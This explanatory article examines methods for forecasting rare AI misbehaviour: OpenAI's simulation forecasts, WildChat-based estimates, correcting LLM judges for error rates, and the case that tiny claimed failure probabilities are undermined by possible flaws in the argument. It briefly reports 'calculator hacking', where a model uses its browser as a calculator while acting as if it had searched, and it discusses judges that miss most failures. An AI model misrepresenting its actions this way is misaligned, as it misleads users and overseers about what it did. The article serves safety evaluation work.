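Assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate as simulation in the typical case, and it avoided simulation's largest error. That error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. In a statistical test planned in advance, the researchers also found no evidence that simulation predicted better than the previous version's rates.

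Simulation did better when behaviour changed a lot. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous version's rate was. Developers most need forecasts for these categories, but nobody knows which they are until after release.

Simulation also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. Both figures match the paper, but they come from only 13 cases, of which simulation got 12 right and challenging prompts got seven. Three of the six errors by challenging prompts were ties, because those prompts drew no extremist content from any version and so couldn't show a change. When small changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16. In nine of the 13 cases with large changes, the researchers made the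 forecasts after the model's release.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. In April 2026, after the release, they revised the forecasts because they had improved the simulation. They made the revision the day before any of them looked at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured their method, and published the results for every stage.

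To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. These differences accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' requests therefore mattered less here than the realism of the simulation, but the researchers warn that this may not hold for a model with major new abilities.

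OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit isn't in the paper, but it matches the sample size of about 200,000 conversations for each of the three older versions, where a single case would be a rate of 1 in 200,000. At that rate, a million conversations with one response each would contain five failures every day if that were the daily volume. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the threshold was about 1 in 35,000, even with 700,000 conversations, because the researchers assumed that their search would reliably find only kinds that appeared at least ten times.

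OpenAI evaluated its own method, using its own models as judges and private data that outsiders can't examine. The same judge scored both the simulated and the real conversations. If it missed half the failures in each, the forecasts could look accurate even though the true rates were twice as high.

### A public substitute

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with older OpenAI models that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right 64% of the time about which of two models had the lower rate in a category.

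Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories closest to agent tasks. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages. WildChat is therefore useful as a rough check on chatbots but not yet on agents.

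### A judge with more false alarms than failures

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. In one million conversations, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so about 92% of its flags are false. The share of conversations it flags is about 11 times the true failure rate.

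If s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and b is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, the share f of all conversations that it flags is

f = s p + b (1 − p)

Solving for the failure rate gives

p = (f − b) / (s − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for tests in which a language model is the judge. In the example, f is 0.00109, so p is 0.00009 / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000.

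The formula requires estimates of s and b, which come from comparing the judge's decisions with human labels. This is fairly easy for common outcomes. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers give a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. When failures are rare, b has to be known much more precisely. A sample of 10,000 harmless conversations would contain about ten false flags, give or take three. That uncertainty alone makes the error in p about 3.5 in 10,000, more than three times p itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of p would take about 12 million labelled harmless conversations.

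Having people read the 1,090 or so flagged conversations takes much less work. They would find the 90 real failures, and dividing 90 by 0.9 gives the correct total of 100. This method doesn't require b, but it still requires s, which is hard to measure in ordinary use. A random check of 1,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly find none of the ten failures the judge missed. Testers can measure s on failures they provoke deliberately, but those may be easier for the judge to catch.

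The judge's error rates may also change from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that condition on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's s − b was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

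When failures are rare, even a slight change in the judge's false-flag rate can distort the estimate badly. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the new version's style raises the judge's false flags from 1 to 1.2 per 1,000. The old correction then gives a failure rate of 3.2 in 10,000. Fiedler recommends checking that s − b is not too small, because a small value makes the correction unstable. But s − b is about 0.9 in this example, so that check would not reveal the problem.

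The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because it then gives a failure rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this for a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a commercial AI agent. It concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative. This is fair if nobody has measured s, but too strong if s is known, because n conversations without a flag still give an upper bound of about 3/(sn) on the failure rate. For 3,000 conversations and a judge that catches a fifth of failures, the bound is 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a judge that catches every failure.

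### When the calculation may be wrong

Each of these corrections adds another step at which an estimate can go wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that the possibility of error limits how small a probability anyone can credibly claim. Their argument has three premises:

1. A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound.
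2. Even a careful argument may be unsound, and the chance of this is often much larger than the tiny probability it produces.
3. If the argument is unsound, the event is probably more likely than the calculation says.

If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000, the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

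The formula multiplies the chance that the calculation is wrong by the probability of the event if the calculation is wrong. The total can therefore be smaller than the chance of error, although people sometimes summarise the argument by saying that a probability can't be trusted below that chance. In the example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is compatible with a total of one in a million.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though many were only rounding or copying mistakes. Serious flaws also occur in physics when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists expected the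 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

One objection to the third premise is that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes such an error in an assessment of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Under one set of assumptions, physicists had put the risk below 1 in 5,000. After a critic found problems in the analysis, they lowered this limit to 1 in 50,000. Ord and colleagues accept that errors can occur in either direction in general, but they reply that almost any alternative to an extremely small probability is larger. This seems right for one in a billion but is less convincing for 1 in 5,000.

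### A claim of one in a billion

Suppose a developer claims that an assistant fails once in a billion conversations. The model gives a harmful answer in 1 conversation in 100,000, and a separate filter misses 1 harmful answer in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a billion.

The first premise clearly applies, because the multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. The second is also plausible, since programs written by separate teams have failed together far more often than independence predicts. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the filter misses every harmful answer the model gives. The failure rate in that case is 1 in 100,000, so the third premise holds too. The expected failure rate is then

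0.99 × 1 in a billion + 0.01 × 1 in 100,000 ≈ 1 in 10 million

The expected rate is about 100 times the claimed rate. At one million conversations a day, the claimed rate would produce one failure in nearly three years, while the expected rate would produce one every ten days. For the extra risk to be no larger than the claimed rate, the assessor would have to put the chance of the flaw at no more than 1 in 10,000.

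But the average describes neither possibility well. If the safeguards are independent, there will probably be no failure for years. If they aren't, there will be about ten a day, and a good judge would reveal the mistake almost immediately. The argument therefore matters most when a single failure would be catastrophic, because nobody can wait for failures to expose the error.

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a claim with several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, which is just low enough for the developer's claim. However, two arguments that use the same test conversations and judge may well share a flaw.

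Another option is to make a weaker claim, as Bishop and colleagues describe in the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, but in the early 1990s experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted this, and engineers later supported the figure with 5,000 simulated emergencies.
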